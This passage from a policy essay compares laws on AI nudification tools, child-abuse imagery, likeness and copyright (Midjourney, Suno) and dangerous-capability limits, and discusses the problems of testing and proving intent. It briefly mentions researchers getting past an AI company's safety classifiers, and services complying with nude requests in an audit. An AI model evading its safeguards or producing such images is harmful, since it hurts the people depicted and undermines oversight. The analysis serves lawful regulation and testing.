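| Rule | What it prohibits or requires | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | No tools for making abuse images | The maker's intention |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | No developing or distributing such a system | Abuse images as the sole intent |
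| Tennessee HB 0769 | No knowingly making, holding or distributing tools for child abuse images | What the tool was designed for |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | No service may let users nudify identifiable people | What the service does |
| Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours | A valid request |

A chatbot like Grok would probably fall outside the Texas rule because it also answers questions and writes code, but Minnesota's rule would cover it. Minnesota's rule comes closest to requiring a result, because a service could breach it however good its filters were. To avoid banning ordinary photo editors, it exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. This distinction works today, but it may become harder to apply as ordinary editors add AI features that do the skilled work.

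Rules based on a tool's purpose are easier on honest providers of general tools, who can often point to other uses, but they give those providers little reason to add filters. The EU rule considers both what a tool can produce and whether it lacks adequate safeguards. This avoids being too hard on honest providers while still giving them a reason to add filters, but it leads to long disputes over which safeguards are adequate.

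### Legal words without a measurement

Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, examined how investigators could apply these laws. They found that many legal terms, including "identifiable", have no agreed technical test. No official guidance they examined specifies how closely a generated person must resemble a real one, or whether software has to agree with a human investigator. In one study they cite, a face matcher linked synthetic faces to real people in the training data, but human reviewers found no visible face in some of the matches.

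This is less of a problem for nudification than for a clause protecting Harrison Ford. A provider asked to undress the person in a photograph doesn't need to know who it is, because it can refuse to undress anyone who looks real. A list of protected faces would be of little use anyway, since most victims are not famous. Mai and colleagues cite research on the forum 4chan in which non-celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies.

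Intent is harder to prove. Police may seize a computer with an image generator on it but no prompts or pictures. They can test what the model can make, but a general model may also be able to make explicit pictures. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring how readily the seized model makes abusive material compared with other content, or how much an add-on file increases that ability. Nobody has yet established how much specialisation would prove intent, and there are no past prosecutions to follow.

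The ability may also be spread over several files. Someone might combine an ordinary program that fills in parts of a picture with a LoRA trained on a particular woman's face to make nude pictures of her, which neither file does alone. Filling in part of a picture can also bring back nudity that researchers thought they had removed from a model. A regulator that tests each component separately could therefore pass a dangerous combination.

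Another way to prove a case would be to show that someone trained the model on illegal pictures. Tests for whether a given picture was in the training data are not yet reliable enough for court, where a false accusation would be serious. They work better on small files trained on few examples, as abusive LoRAs often are, but investigators still need to know which picture or person to look for.

It is also unclear whether a model's weights could count as illegal pictures. Guidance in the United States and the UK treats data that can be converted into an image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. A zip file always yields the same picture, whereas a model rarely reproduces its training pictures exactly. In one experiment, researchers recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training pictures, about 0.03 per cent.

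### When testing is itself a crime

A provider that must "demonstrably" prevent child sexual abuse material has to test for it, but a successful attack would create an illegal picture. The EU ban therefore makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and its recitals mention tests of whether a system complies. Whether a tester is safe from prosecution still depends on the country. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act creates a defence in England and Wales for government-approved organisations, but it was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote. The United States has no equivalent.

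Testers can check directly whether a system will produce intimate pictures of adults by using photographs of consenting volunteers. In an audit that Mai and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests for nude pictures.

Most researchers who study child abuse material use substitutes, such as adult nudity. Their results may not carry over, because a model may represent the two kinds of content differently. The problem is smaller for a service that bans all nudity, because its testers can make lawful requests for adult nudes and count every nude picture as a failure. A service that permits adult nudity needs a classifier that can tell adults from children, and the classifier's developers often can't legally test it on child abuse material.

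A detector can sometimes check a model without generating anything. One method feeds random noise through a model with a LoRA attached and classifies the resulting activations. A website that hosts models could use it to screen uploads. But such methods recognise a category of content rather than a particular victim, and it isn't clear how well they work when someone disguises a file.

### Feasibility in the Midjourney case

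Disney and NBCUniversal's copyright suit against Midjourney raises the question of what a provider can reasonably prevent. The studios argue that Midjourney already filters violence, so it can filter their characters too. Midjourney answers that it can't police tens of millions of users.

Under American law, the difficulty of preventing a copy does not excuse a company that made it, but feasibility can still affect liability for users' copies and the size of damages. A company is liable for its users' infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. The maximum award for each work rises from the usual $30,000 to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and ignoring an easy safeguard makes a company look wilful.

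The studios have a strong case when a user types a character's name, because a list of names is much simpler to enforce than a ban on violence, which is a broad category with unclear limits. In Sony's tests, some services refused nearly every prompt that named a character. Indirect prompts are harder to filter, and no service in those tests blocked all protected content. A court could reasonably expect Midjourney to block named characters, but not to catch everything with a filter.

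Midjourney's point about its number of users is weaker than it sounds, because software checks requests automatically and more users bring in more revenue. Human judgment is the expensive part. If 20 million users each made one picture a week, and one picture in 1,000 needed a person to spend 15 minutes deciding whether it was a lawful parody, Midjourney would need about 125 full-time reviewers. It could avoid most of that work by blocking every recognisable character, but that would also block lawful parody and criticism.

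If the studios win an injunction against Midjourney, federal rules will require it to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail. "Do not produce Disney characters" would leave the same gaps as a vague licence, so the court would need something like the specification for Han Solo, with a detector and a way to settle disputed pictures.

Suno, whose model generates songs, faces claims over the likeness of voices. American copyright in a recording does not prevent someone else from imitating its sound, so singers must rely mainly on laws that protect likeness. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The court limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A model can produce a similar voice when the user has only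 described a style of singing, which makes it hard to say who deliberately imitated whom. A filter that blocks singers' names wouldn't catch that request. Suno would need a tool that matches voices, with a threshold that doesn't also block every singer who happens to sound like someone famous.

### Limits on dangerous capabilities

Governments also want to stop models from helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. A law could apply the EU's formula to this problem by prohibiting a provider from releasing a model without adequate safeguards if it would foreseeably give such help without much modification. Biologists and security staff could still use capable models.

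Forbidden code would be much harder to define than forbidden intimate images. The EU's recitals list the body parts that count as intimate, so a reviewer can usually tell from a picture whether it shows one, though judging consent requires other evidence. Code doesn't reveal its purpose, because the same program may help a company find a flaw in its own network or help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's classifiers for computer security blocked many harmless requests for this reason, and a legal definition would face the same difficulty. A regulator would probably have to test what a model enables people to do instead of judging its answers one at a time.

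A tolerable failure rate also means something different for pictures than for weapons. Each forbidden picture harms the person it shows, so halving the number of pictures does a lot of good. A single answer about weapons is rarely enough to cause harm, but one user who gets a full set of answers could kill thousands of people. For weapons, a regulator should therefore care less about the average failure rate than about how much effort it takes to get the full set.

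Removing a set of instructions after 48 hours would achieve little, because someone who has read them can keep using them. Fixing the fault in the safeguards still helps, as when Anthropic retrained a classifier after Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, but someone has to discover the fault first. A person who gets help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet, unlike the victim of a nude picture, who may report it. Rules on dangerous capabilities therefore depend more on monitoring and outside testing than on complaints.

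The difference is greatest for open-weight models. The EU ban lets a provider's duty to correct misuse depend on how it released the system. That is a sensible compromise for nudity, because models that can draw nudes are already public and one more adds little. But if a new model is the first to give useful help with a weapon, its provider can't recall the copies, so a rule has to apply before release. Filtering the training data probably gives more lasting protection against a model helping with dangerous biology than against it reproducing an actor's face, though filtering did little to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

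Regulators would also face the testing problem. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless questions to measure knowledge of dangerous biology, and researchers on child abuse material use lawful pictures. Neither substitute proves how a model would respond to the dangerous or illegal material itself. A law on dangerous capabilities would need to authorise specific organisations to run the real tests, as section 111 is meant to do in England and Wales.
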